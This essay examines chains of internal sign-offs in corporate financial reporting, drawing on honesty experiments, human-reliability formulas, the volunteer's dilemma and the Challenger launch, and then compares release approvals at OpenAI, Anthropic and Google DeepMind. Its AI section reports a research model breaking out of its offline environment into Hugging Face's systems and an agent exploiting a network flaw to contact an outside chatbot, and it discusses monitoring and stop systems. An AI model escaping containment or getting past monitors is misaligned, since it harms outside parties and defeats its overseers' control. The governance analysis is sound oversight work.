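The clerk may have other reasons to keep quiet. Once Kemp has signed, reporting the email means accusing the boss of making a false statement, rather than just raising a question about a sale. The clerk might also think that Kemp was willing to sign because she knows something that settles the matter. Participants in the experiment knew about the fraud, so they had less room for that doubt than a real clerk would.

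The experiment starts after a fraud has happened and a manager has lied about it, so it can't measure how many managers would have behaved better because they had to sign. A cascade could prevent some frauds and make others harder to discover, and the total effect would depend on how many there were of each. Lowe and colleagues suggest that audit committees and senior executives weigh the drawbacks of sub-certification against its benefits, which is sensible but difficult when nobody has a good estimate of either.

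The witness in this experiment, a clerk, also had no form of her own to sign. If she had to answer a question about side agreements, she could no longer keep quiet without lying. That is a reason to ask more junior people to sign, though a longer chain of sign-offs creates other problems. A company could also tell employees plainly that a manager's signature doesn't relieve them of the duty to report what they know. This is easy to do, and it addresses the mechanism that the researchers found.

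*Effectiveness of Formal and Informal Controls in Deterring Misreporting* (2026) reports a survey of 145 middle managers at American manufacturing firms. Managers whose superiors had delegated more decisions to them were more likely to misreport, and a tendency to blame superiors, rules or systems for their own actions partly explained the link. A manager who thinks this way could sign a sub-certification and still feel that whoever asked for it was really responsible.

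The link between delegation and misreporting was weaker where managers believed that adequate formal channels for reporting wrongdoing existed. But among managers who were especially inclined to shift responsibility, that belief was associated with more misreporting. The survey didn't measure whether anyone used the channels, and it can't establish cause. Still, the findings make it less safe to assume that a company can cancel out the effect Lowe and colleagues found just by adding a hotline.

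### The accountants' pay

Signing a form does not change how managers are paid. If Kemp's bonus depends on the division's sales, what she has to report on the form may cost her money. *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, summarises research on such incentives by Christopher Armstrong, John Kepler, David Larcker and Shawn Shi. They compared the pay of lower-level accounting staff with indicators of accounting quality at 384 listed American companies between 2000 and 2004.

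Companies tended to produce better financial reports when they paid these employees more in total, and worse ones when they tied more of that pay to earnings or the share price. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. Armstrong thinks ordinary accountants are unlikely to start a fraud but may ignore one, which a clean sub-certification also allows them to do.

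After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies with weaker reports tended to raise their accountants' pay, and reports improved most at the companies that raised it most. That makes it a little less likely that well-paid accountants simply end up at well-run companies. But these companies were also spending more on compliance generally, and some of the improvement may have come from better systems, stricter auditors or the new certificates. The researchers did not separate companies with sub-certifications from those without, so their results can't show whether pay matters more than signing.

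The designers of a cascade can easily forget to consider how the signers are paid. Senior executives often set the pay plans of the people who sign for them. Murray notes that executives could use those plans to encourage complicity, and that boards and audit committees should therefore monitor pay. If a company pays its divisional controllers for hitting earnings targets, then asks them each quarter to report anything that would reduce earnings, the pay will probably influence them more than the form does.

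### From students to executives

Hardly any of the people in these experiments were executives. Ang and Cheng's subjects were students with an imaginary project, and most of the honesty research involves small sums. In Kiel, the most anyone could earn from the puzzles was €10, while Tolstedt had millions of dollars' worth of Wells Fargo shares. A promise that has a small effect on someone who could cheat for a few euros may not have the same effect on someone whose career depends on the answer, because the larger temptation could outweigh it. But executives also have more reason to take the form seriously, because a false sub-certification can lead to a fine or a ban, whereas the Kiel students had no reason to expect any punishment.

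The use of students as participants is probably not the main difficulty. The French business students told harmful lies about as often as students of other subjects, and Kristal and colleagues found the same result among students, local residents and online workers. Researchers can also recruit managers. In *The Effect of Ethical Commitment Reminder and Reciprocity in the Workplace*, Ferdiansah, Chong and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on misreporting with 124 managers, although it concerned reminders from ethics training, not signatures.

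Hypothetical cases are a bigger problem, particularly for Lowe and colleagues, who measured what people intended to do. Saying that one would report the boss carries no risk. In whistleblowing research, people who score higher on tests of moral reasoning say they would report more in imaginary cases, but a field experiment found the opposite. The difference in willingness between two versions of the same imaginary case may be more reliable than the level in either, because people probably exaggerate their courage in both. Even so, a signature that changes answers on a questionnaire may have little effect on a manager who has a mortgage to pay or fears dismissal.

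The largest gap in the evidence is on repeated signing. Participants in these experiments typically make one promise on one day. Kemp signs every quarter, so after five years she will have signed twenty forms. By then she may no longer read the wording that made her stop and think the first time. She may also have earlier forms to defend, because if she admits in July that distributors can return pumps, someone will ask about the form she signed in April. Ang and Cheng's second decision comes closest to testing this, and it involved perhaps 33 people deciding twice.

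Companies could learn more by randomly giving half of their divisions a general form and the other half a form with three specific questions. After two years, they would count the exceptions in each group and the errors that auditors later found. A single company with 20 or 30 signers would learn very little because serious errors are rare, but the firms that supply sub-certification software could run the comparison across hundreds of clients.

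Until someone does, the experiments are more useful for designing a form than for judging its benefits. They give reasonable grounds for asking signers about named facts and how they checked them, and they show that a boss's signature could discourage a subordinate from speaking up. They don't measure how many errors a cascade catches in a year. An executive who believes that her managers are more careful because they sign may be right, but she is relying mostly on her own experience.

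## How much does each further signature add?

Suppose that Kemp never saw the email about returns and signed a clean form. Four other people still have to approve the figures before the report goes out: the division's president, the corporate controller, the chief financial officer and the chief executive. If each of the five has a 0.2 chance of missing a fault like this one, the company looks very safe. Multiplying 0.2 by itself five times gives 0.00032, so all five would miss only about one fault in 3,000. (The 0.2 is only an illustration, and real miss rates could be much higher or lower.)

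The multiplication works only if each signer checks for the fault independently and tells someone who can correct the report. Signers may miss the same things, or each may leave the check to somebody else. Even if one of them finds the fault, word of it may not reach the top.

### When signers have the same blind spots

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have a similar problem, because an operator who has made one mistake is often more likely to make the next. Many use formulas from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An October 1980 draft on the NRC's website explains how Swain and Guttmann arrived at the formulas.

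Swain and Guttmann start with N, the probability that someone would fail at a task considered on its own. For tasks with "high dependence", they estimate that the probability of failure rises to (1 + N)/2, halfway between N and 1, if the previous task has failed. If N is 0.2, a signer will miss a fault with probability 0.6 when the previous signer has missed it. The probability that all five signers miss it is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 2.6%, which is 81 times what it would be if they were independent.

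The handbook has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out all five formulas, which give these results for the five signers:

| Dependence | Chance that a later signer also misses the fault | With N = 0.2 | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 0.032% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 0.066% |
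| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.31 | 0.20% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.60 | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20% |

The formulas rest on judgment more than their form suggests. Swain and Guttmann chose them because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and described the values as interim. They had tried spacing the three middle levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to certain failure, but dropped that version because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They also said that much of the handbook rested on their own judgment. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

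Yang and Park's own estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, are among the first attempts to replace that judgment with data. In the eight pairs of actions they list, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% of the way to certain failure. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. Because the same student performed both actions, the results are also weak evidence of how well one person checks another. The 2.6% is therefore a rough guide to how much dependence could matter, and is too uncertain to quote as the failure rate of a five-signature chain.

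The handbook is more useful for thinking about where dependence comes from. In one of its examples, a taxpayer takes his records to a tax preparation firm. If he also works out the return himself, the two calculations are independent. But if his expense records are wrong but believable, the firm will repeat the error because it has no other source.

The corporate controller is in the same position as the firm. She can recalculate the pumps division's revenue and catch an addition error, but she works from the contract on file, which doesn't include the returns arrangement. Neither the chief financial officer nor the chief executive has a better source.

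Blind spots of this kind are worse than the high-dependence formula suggests. Under the formula, each extra signer still catches 40% of the faults that reach her, so a long enough chain would catch nearly everything. Suppose instead that each signer still misses 20% of faults overall, but that 5% of faults leave no trace in any document the signers see, and the signers are independent on all the others. Five signers together would then miss 5.0% of faults, and fifty would miss the same percentage.

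A further signer helps more if they have different information or check in a different way. Swain and Guttmann thought that someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again from the top is highly dependent on the first attempt, and much less so if they add from the bottom. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic almost independent, but doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction, which people tend to read the same way twice. Swain and Guttmann also expected more dependence between people of similar status, training and responsibilities, which describes a chain of accountants fairly well.

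A US Department of Energy standard on checking equipment (1993) gives related advice. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the valve will naturally assume the operator did it correctly. The standard therefore favours a verifier who comes later and checks the label and valve personally. In the pumps case, someone at head office would write to the distributor before hearing why the division thinks the sale is sound.

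### When each signer leaves it to the others

A letter to the distributor would protect all five signers from a wrong report, but each of them would rather someone else wrote it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game. One volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, but the volunteer does less well than if someone else had stepped forward, and everyone loses if nobody does.

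Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gives the payoffs. Let U be what a correct report is worth to each signer, and let K, which is less than U, be what a signer loses by checking. If at least one signer checks, those who checked get U − K and the rest get U. If nobody checks, everyone gets nothing. A signer's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, since she would skip checking if she knew a colleague would check, and would check if she knew nobody else would.

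If the signers are all alike and can't see what the others are doing, the natural solution is for each to skip the check with the same probability, q. With m signers, q follows in four steps:

1. A signer who checks gets U − K for certain.
2. A signer who skips gets U unless the other m − 1 signers all skip too, which happens with probability q^(m−1). On average she gets U × (1 − q^(m−1)).
3. She is willing to leave it to chance only if the two are equal, which means that q^(m−1) = K/U.
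4. The chance that all m signers skip is q^m, which is therefore (K/U)^(m/(m−1)).

If checking costs a tenth of what a correct report is worth to a signer, K/U is 0.1, and the results are:

| Signers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |

Someone who signs alone always checks, because nobody else will. Each further signer makes it more likely that nobody does, although the chance stays below 10% at this ratio of cost to value. The cost of checking matters more than the number of signers. If checking costs half of what a correct report is worth, the chance that nobody checks is 25% with two signers and 42% with five.

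The game also has solutions in which one particular signer checks and the others rely on her. A company can arrange this by naming the person who must write to the distributor. Diekmann's experiments gave this approach some support. When some players gave up less by volunteering than others did, the equal-indifference calculation predicted behaviour badly, and theories in which the players settle on an obvious candidate predicted it better.

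Signers in a cascade also sign in order, which affects who checks. If each signer could see what the earlier ones had done, the last would check whenever nobody else had, so the earlier signers could leave the work to her. In a company, the last signer is the chief executive, who is probably the worst placed of the five to know what a sales manager promised. If she sees only clean forms, she may not realise that nobody has checked. This is another reason to have signers state on the form what they did.

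Inspection can remove the dilemma. Suppose someone inspects each signer's work with probability a, and a signer caught without having checked loses s. If a colleague is already going to check, a signer's only gain from checking too is avoiding an expected loss of a × s, so checking is worthwhile if a × s exceeds K, the cost of checking. If no colleague is going to check, she has even more reason to do it. So when a × s exceeds K, she should check whatever she expects the others to do, and the number of signers no longer matters.

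The inspections don't have to be frequent. Suppose a proper check takes half a day, and being caught without one is as bad for a manager as losing ten days' work, counting both lost bonus and embarrassment. Then a has to be more than 5%. A company with 20 signers would exceed that by picking two forms at random each quarter and asking to see the work behind them.

Inspection below the threshold still helps because it lowers the net cost of checking from K to K − (a × s). In the five-signer example, if inspection halves this cost, the chance that nobody checks falls from 5.6% to 2.4%.

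This works only if the inspector looks at the signer's work. If a company punishes signers only when an error comes to light, someone who expects a colleague to catch the error can still safely skip the check. The calculation also assumes that people respond to inspection by checking more. Ang and Cheng's experiment is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it, because the possibility of an audit removed the benefit of signing.

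### What people do when they share a check

Diekmann connected his game with what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility. In their 1968 experiment, students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If five listeners each independently had a 31% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so about 84% of the time, so the victim would be no more likely to get help than with one listener.

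Hospital drug rounds are closer to a cascade than the students' sudden emergency among strangers, because the check is routine and staff record it. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses complied with double-checking rules more than 90% of the time, but that truly independent double checks took place in only 1% of cases. Where double-checking was mandatory, they found no significant link between it and medication errors.

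Mandatory checks could prevent some errors that the study could not detect. But the gap between 90% and 1% is large, and the signatures alone would have shown only the 90%. In focus groups that Human Reliability also describes, intensive-care nurses mentioned obstacles including complacency about routine checks and difficulty finding a second nurse. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) adds deference to authority, which would probably also make it hard for a corporate controller to question a division president.

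Adding signatures is nevertheless a common response to a mistake. Slides on the NRC's website describe a patient who received 2,700 units of radiation instead of 1,800 because staff forgot to change a helmet during treatment. Afterwards, a physician, a physicist and a nurse all had to check every dose. The presenter thought double and triple checks add relatively little because people rely on one another, especially when they rarely find anything wrong. Staff also put larger labels on the helmets to make them readable on the monitor, which may well have helped more.

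The political scientist Scott Sagan made the stronger claim that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He gave this warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after experts had urged Congress to add guards following the attacks of September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error is a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once, as when a new guard is working with the attackers and helps them past the others. Social shirking is the same problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Overcompensation happens when people feel so well protected that they take greater risks.

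Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simplified security system supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that don't affect each other's performance. He thought the same issues arise wherever an organisation decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

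Of the three, overcompensation may be the least obvious in a company. A finance chief who knows that forty managers have signed might accept a shorter close or spend less time on the draft. The signatures would then replace some of the checking they were supposed to add to.

### The warning that did not reach the top

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings, which sealed the joints in its booster rockets, had failed in cold weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the people who decided to launch did not know that the engineers had objected.

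NASA approved launches through a process much like a cascade. Contractors certified in writing that their equipment was ready. NASA's project managers, at what it called Level III, reviewed these certificates and passed their own endorsements to the shuttle programme manager at Level II, Arnold Aldrich. The final review was at Level I, under Jesse Moore, the head of space flight.

Joseph Kilminster signed for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, on 9 January. Six days later he and Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, signed the endorsement. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, nor did anything else in the several inches of paper the reviews produced.

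Both men knew of the problem. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to a back-up seal, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Aldrich later went through the readiness reviews to see what his office had received. One review had described the O-ring damage with figures and limited concern. A later one referred back to it, and the reviews after that mentioned only another instance that was "not of concern". The booster project had also decided not to class the damage as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

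On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers heard that the temperature would fall far below anything the boosters had flown in. In a conference call at 5:45 p.m. they raised the problem with NASA. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of the shuttle project office, suggested informing Aldrich, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it.

In a longer call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers and engineers then left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind,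 and Kilminster signed a recommendation to launch and faxed it to NASA.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove the boosters were ready, but that night he felt it had to prove they weren't, and it couldn't. A company can make the same mistake if it treats a clean form as normal and asks a manager with a doubt to prove the accounts are wrong, which Kemp couldn't have done from one email.

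At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring question a Level III matter that his level had resolved. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, that some Thiokol people had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas saw Kilminster's signed fax but did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside the formal reporting line.

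The engineers' advice not to launch reached Lucas as a concern, and then as a resolved concern. It did not reach Moore, Aldrich or the launch director. The signature on the fax made things worse by reassuring Lucas, who had heard that some people at Thiokol initially opposed a launch below 53°F.

The Commission concluded that the launch probably would not have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The launch director said the same. People who say after a disaster that they would have stopped it may flatter themselves, but NASA had postponed the launch the day before because of crosswinds, so a delay was possible.

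The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different explanation. She expected to find that managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule, but halfway through a year of reading testimony she decided she had made "a tremendous mistake", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she found NASA had a clear process for making decisions and followed it consistently. Engineers examined the O-rings after each flight and fixed what they could. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

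The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers and the Level III managers did not believe the damage was critical. Vaughan recognised that information was poorly shared, and AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, lists knowledge scattered in separate parts of NASA as one of her two main causes. The accounts differ mainly over whether better reporting would have been enough. People who sincerely think a problem is normal could report it at every level and still persuade everyone to accept it.

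Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better, because it accounts for six waivers and a series of shrinking reports without assuming that anyone hid anything. The Commission's explanation better fits the night before the launch, when a contractor's engineers formally recommended against launching and a deputy suggested telling Aldrich, but the deputy's superior chose not to.

A company would need different precautions against each. To avoid losing warnings, it could send up a note of who disagreed with the resolution along with the original text of an exception. To notice when people have come to treat a problem as normal, it would have to compare this quarter's exceptions with those of the previous two years. If the pumps division reports a returns query every quarter and each description is shorter than the last, somebody should ask why.

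### When another level makes things worse

A doubt can be lost at each handover, and four handovers separate Kemp from the chief executive in the five-person chain. If each person passes on a doubt nine times out of ten, it reaches the chief executive 66% of the time, but this falls to 41% if each passes it on eight times out of ten.

These losses can cancel out the benefit of adding a signer. Suppose the first signer finds and reports 80% of faults. The second passes on 90% of those reports and spots 40% of the faults the first missed, as in the high-dependence formula. The second signer therefore reports 72% plus 8% of all faults, the same 80% as the first signer alone. If later signers pass on reports and spot missed faults at the same rates, and are just as likely to spot faults that someone below has dropped, a third and a fourth signature add nothing either.

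If the second signer loses 20% of the reports, the total falls to 72%, and the company would do better without her signature. If she loses only 5%, the total rises to 84%. So a company may gain more by making sure each level passes on what it hears than by adding another level.

A separate route to the top also helps, such as a hotline or a controller's right to write directly to the audit committee. If that route works half the time, it raises the 66% in the first example to 83%, provided the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. At NASA the failures were related. A joint team of Thiokol and NASA engineers was testing the seals during 1985, and the booster project had begun buying parts for new joint designs, but neither activity reported through Aldrich's office.

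### Most signatures cover different areas

All these calculations concern a single fault that several people could have caught. That fits the vertical part of a cascade, from Kemp up to the chief executive, but most people in a typical cascade probably sign side by side, for different divisions or functions. The head of the valves division is no more likely to find the pumps sale than someone outside the company.

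When signers cover different areas, dependence makes it less likely that any fault gets through, but more likely that all of them do. Suppose five areas each contain one fault, and each area's manager has a 0.2 chance of missing it. If the managers are independent, at least one fault gets through 67% of the time. Swain and Guttmann have a matching formula for success, under which one person's success makes the next more likely. With high dependence, the chance that at least one fault gets through falls to 48%, but the chance that all five do is again 2.6%, compared with 0.032% if the managers are independent. The company would have more quarters with no errors, but also more in which many get through, perhaps because every division had followed the same mistaken instruction from head office.

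The value of one more signature therefore depends mainly on where it goes. A signer added to an area where nobody was checking catches 80% of the faults there. Under high dependence, adding a fifth signer to approve the same figures reduces the share of missed faults from 4.3% to 2.6%. Both signatures take about the same effort to collect and count equally in the total number of forms returned.

Giving each signer a separate area should also make people less likely to leave the check to others, because a manager who signs only for her own warehouse can't expect a colleague to count the stock. The same risk returns when every signer vouches for the whole report, or where two areas overlap, as sales and accounting do over the returns arrangement. Warnings can still get lost when everyone has a separate area, though companies whose managers send their forms straight to head office have fewer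 handovers than NASA did.

The calculations also assume that signers miss faults by honest mistake. If the SEC was right, the signers at Tenet and Wells Fargo already knew about the problem and chose not to mention it, so a formula for overlooked faults doesn't apply to them.

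## What internal sign-offs stand behind an AI release today?

At OpenAI, a new frontier model (one of the company's most capable) must pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

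| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | That the environment keeps the model off the internet |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Whether the model slips past restrictions, how it behaves in replays of earlier coding sessions, and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, alerts from the period of staff use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

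The move to staff use matters because the model can then reach the internet, employees' messages, and OpenAI's source code and internal systems. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, divides the decision among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. An appendix gives the chief executive, or someone they designate, the final say on whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk. Under the November arrangements, the advisory group may check the decision at each stage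 but does not commit to always doing so.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU rules. In it, the company also commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. That record draws on recommendations from the advisory group and, where "available and appropriate", from outside experts.

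An internal justification that records what an approval depends on could be more useful than a typical clean sub-certification. If the approval depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, for example, the record should make clear that the approval needs to be reviewed if people get around the filter. But readers outside the company mostly see the system card, a public report on a model's abilities and safety tests, and can't tell how closely it follows the internal justification.

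The board committee has sometimes held up a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays. He added that it had asked for information or more data before its final review "in many other times as well". The committee therefore does more than approve what it receives, but the significance of two delays is hard to judge because the number of models it had reviewed is not public.

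OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing a framework for them. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, but early ones may well fall short of the standard in aviation and nuclear power.

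A reviewer who approves a model also relies on the safeguards working as described. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), when monitoring produces a highest-priority alert, the teams on call should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 20 September an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. It isn't clear whether this was a highest-priority alert. If it was, the response took about five times the 30 minutes allowed by the August procedure. In early September a manager could have truthfully signed that the company had this 30-minute rule without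 knowing whether anyone could keep to it.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A person decides whether to give that order, but the work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Anthropic's named officers and its Risk Reports

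Anthropic used to publish a clearer account of who approved what. Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Those two decided whether the model could go ahead. Before it went ahead, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

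This is the closest public parallel to a cascade of sub-certifications, because evidence went up from the people who tested the model to two named officers. But those officers reported to their own board and the trust, whereas a company files its Section 302 certificates with the SEC, where any investor can read them.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the current edition (2026), it describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. The commentator thezvi counts vetoes for the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the trust among the commitments that matter most in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. These vetoes concern large advances in capability, so they may not apply to every release.

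The main new record is the Risk Report, which assesses the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. It covers what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place, and whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic publishes it with some redactions, alongside the system cards for individual models. When Anthropic introduced these reports, it planned to publish one every three to six months, so they resemble a company's periodic filings more than release approvals do. If Anthropic releases a model between reports without issuing an update, it relies partly on an argument it wrote before the model was ready.

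Some of the judgments behind an approval are hard to check. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Readers of that report can examine the argument for going ahead even if the threshold judgment was wrong, which a form recording only "threshold not crossed" would not allow.

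Anthropic has also published something close to a list of exceptions. In October 2024 it reported that, in the policy's first year:

- it had finished its latest evaluations three days late;
- it had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, although the wording could be read as requiring an update;
- some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability;
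- tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The third seems the most important because a poorly run test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the model, and it began tracking such gaps.

It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The change may have been sensible, but Kemp, the controller in the pumps example, can't respond to an awkward sale by rewriting the rule on when to record revenue.

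Employees can raise doubts outside the approval process. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches and protecting those who report them. It includes a way to ask informally about a possible violation. An evaluator could raise a question this way without accusing anybody, as Kemp could if her company invited managers to report doubts at any time.

### Google DeepMind's councils

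Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is organised around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the February 2025 edition, a model that had reached one of these levels could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had judged its safety case adequate. Examples of such bodies included Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside Google.

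Some of the evidence comes from people outside the team that built the model. Google's technical reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", in which separate evaluators keep their test questions from the developers and report the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The developers can't train a model to answer those particular questions, and the evaluators should be less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes.

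Google publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards, and has published reports on how particular models performed under the framework. The 2025 framework specifies what kind of body approves a release, but not which individuals sat on it, whether any of them disagreed, or who made the final decision.

### Is this a cascade?

No public document from the three developers appears to show managers signing formal attestations to a chief executive before a release. The resemblance to a cascade is inferred from the order of events, in which people test a model, others review the results, and someone senior relies on both groups to decide. The companies may keep signed approvals privately, since a large software company would normally record who authorised a launch, but outsiders can't tell whether those records contain statements about evidence or only the name of the person who approved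 the release.

OpenAI's advisory group is in some ways more like a disclosure committee than a chain of sub-certifiers. Its members discuss the evidence and make a recommendation together. A chief executive can learn a good deal from such a discussion, but if the recommendation leaves out an evaluator's doubt, there may be no separate record of it. In a chain of sub-certifiers, that evaluator would have a form on which to write the doubt as an exception.

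OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a heading on "Employee discussions and attestation" in its protocols for outside assessors. But this concerns the assessors' work at the company and doesn't establish that managers attest to a model's safety before the chief executive approves it.

### What the law requires

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and legislators then adopted the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

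California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

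The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also prohibits such statements about whether a developer is following its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals the lower maximum fine for an officer under Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Under the Act, however, the developer pays the fine, no executive has to sign, and a false report carries no prison sentence.

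SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly update their officers and directors on the reports it receives. This gives employees a second way to warn the company's leaders, as a hotline does in a listed company.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already requires two senior people to sign a cybersecurity certificate each year, but the amended Act doesn't require a matching certificate for AI model safety.

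The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the most detail about the release decision. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those obligations since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

Under the code, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the risk, identifies what would undermine the justification, and describes how the developer decided to go ahead. The wording about foreseeable conditions in OpenAI's governance framework closely follows this requirement. The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for managing and overseeing risk, and to give someone, such as a head of internal audit, the job of assuring the board that the process is adequate. OpenAI names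 the board of its Irish subsidiary as the overseer for EU purposes. None of this requires a chief executive to personally certify that a model is safe.

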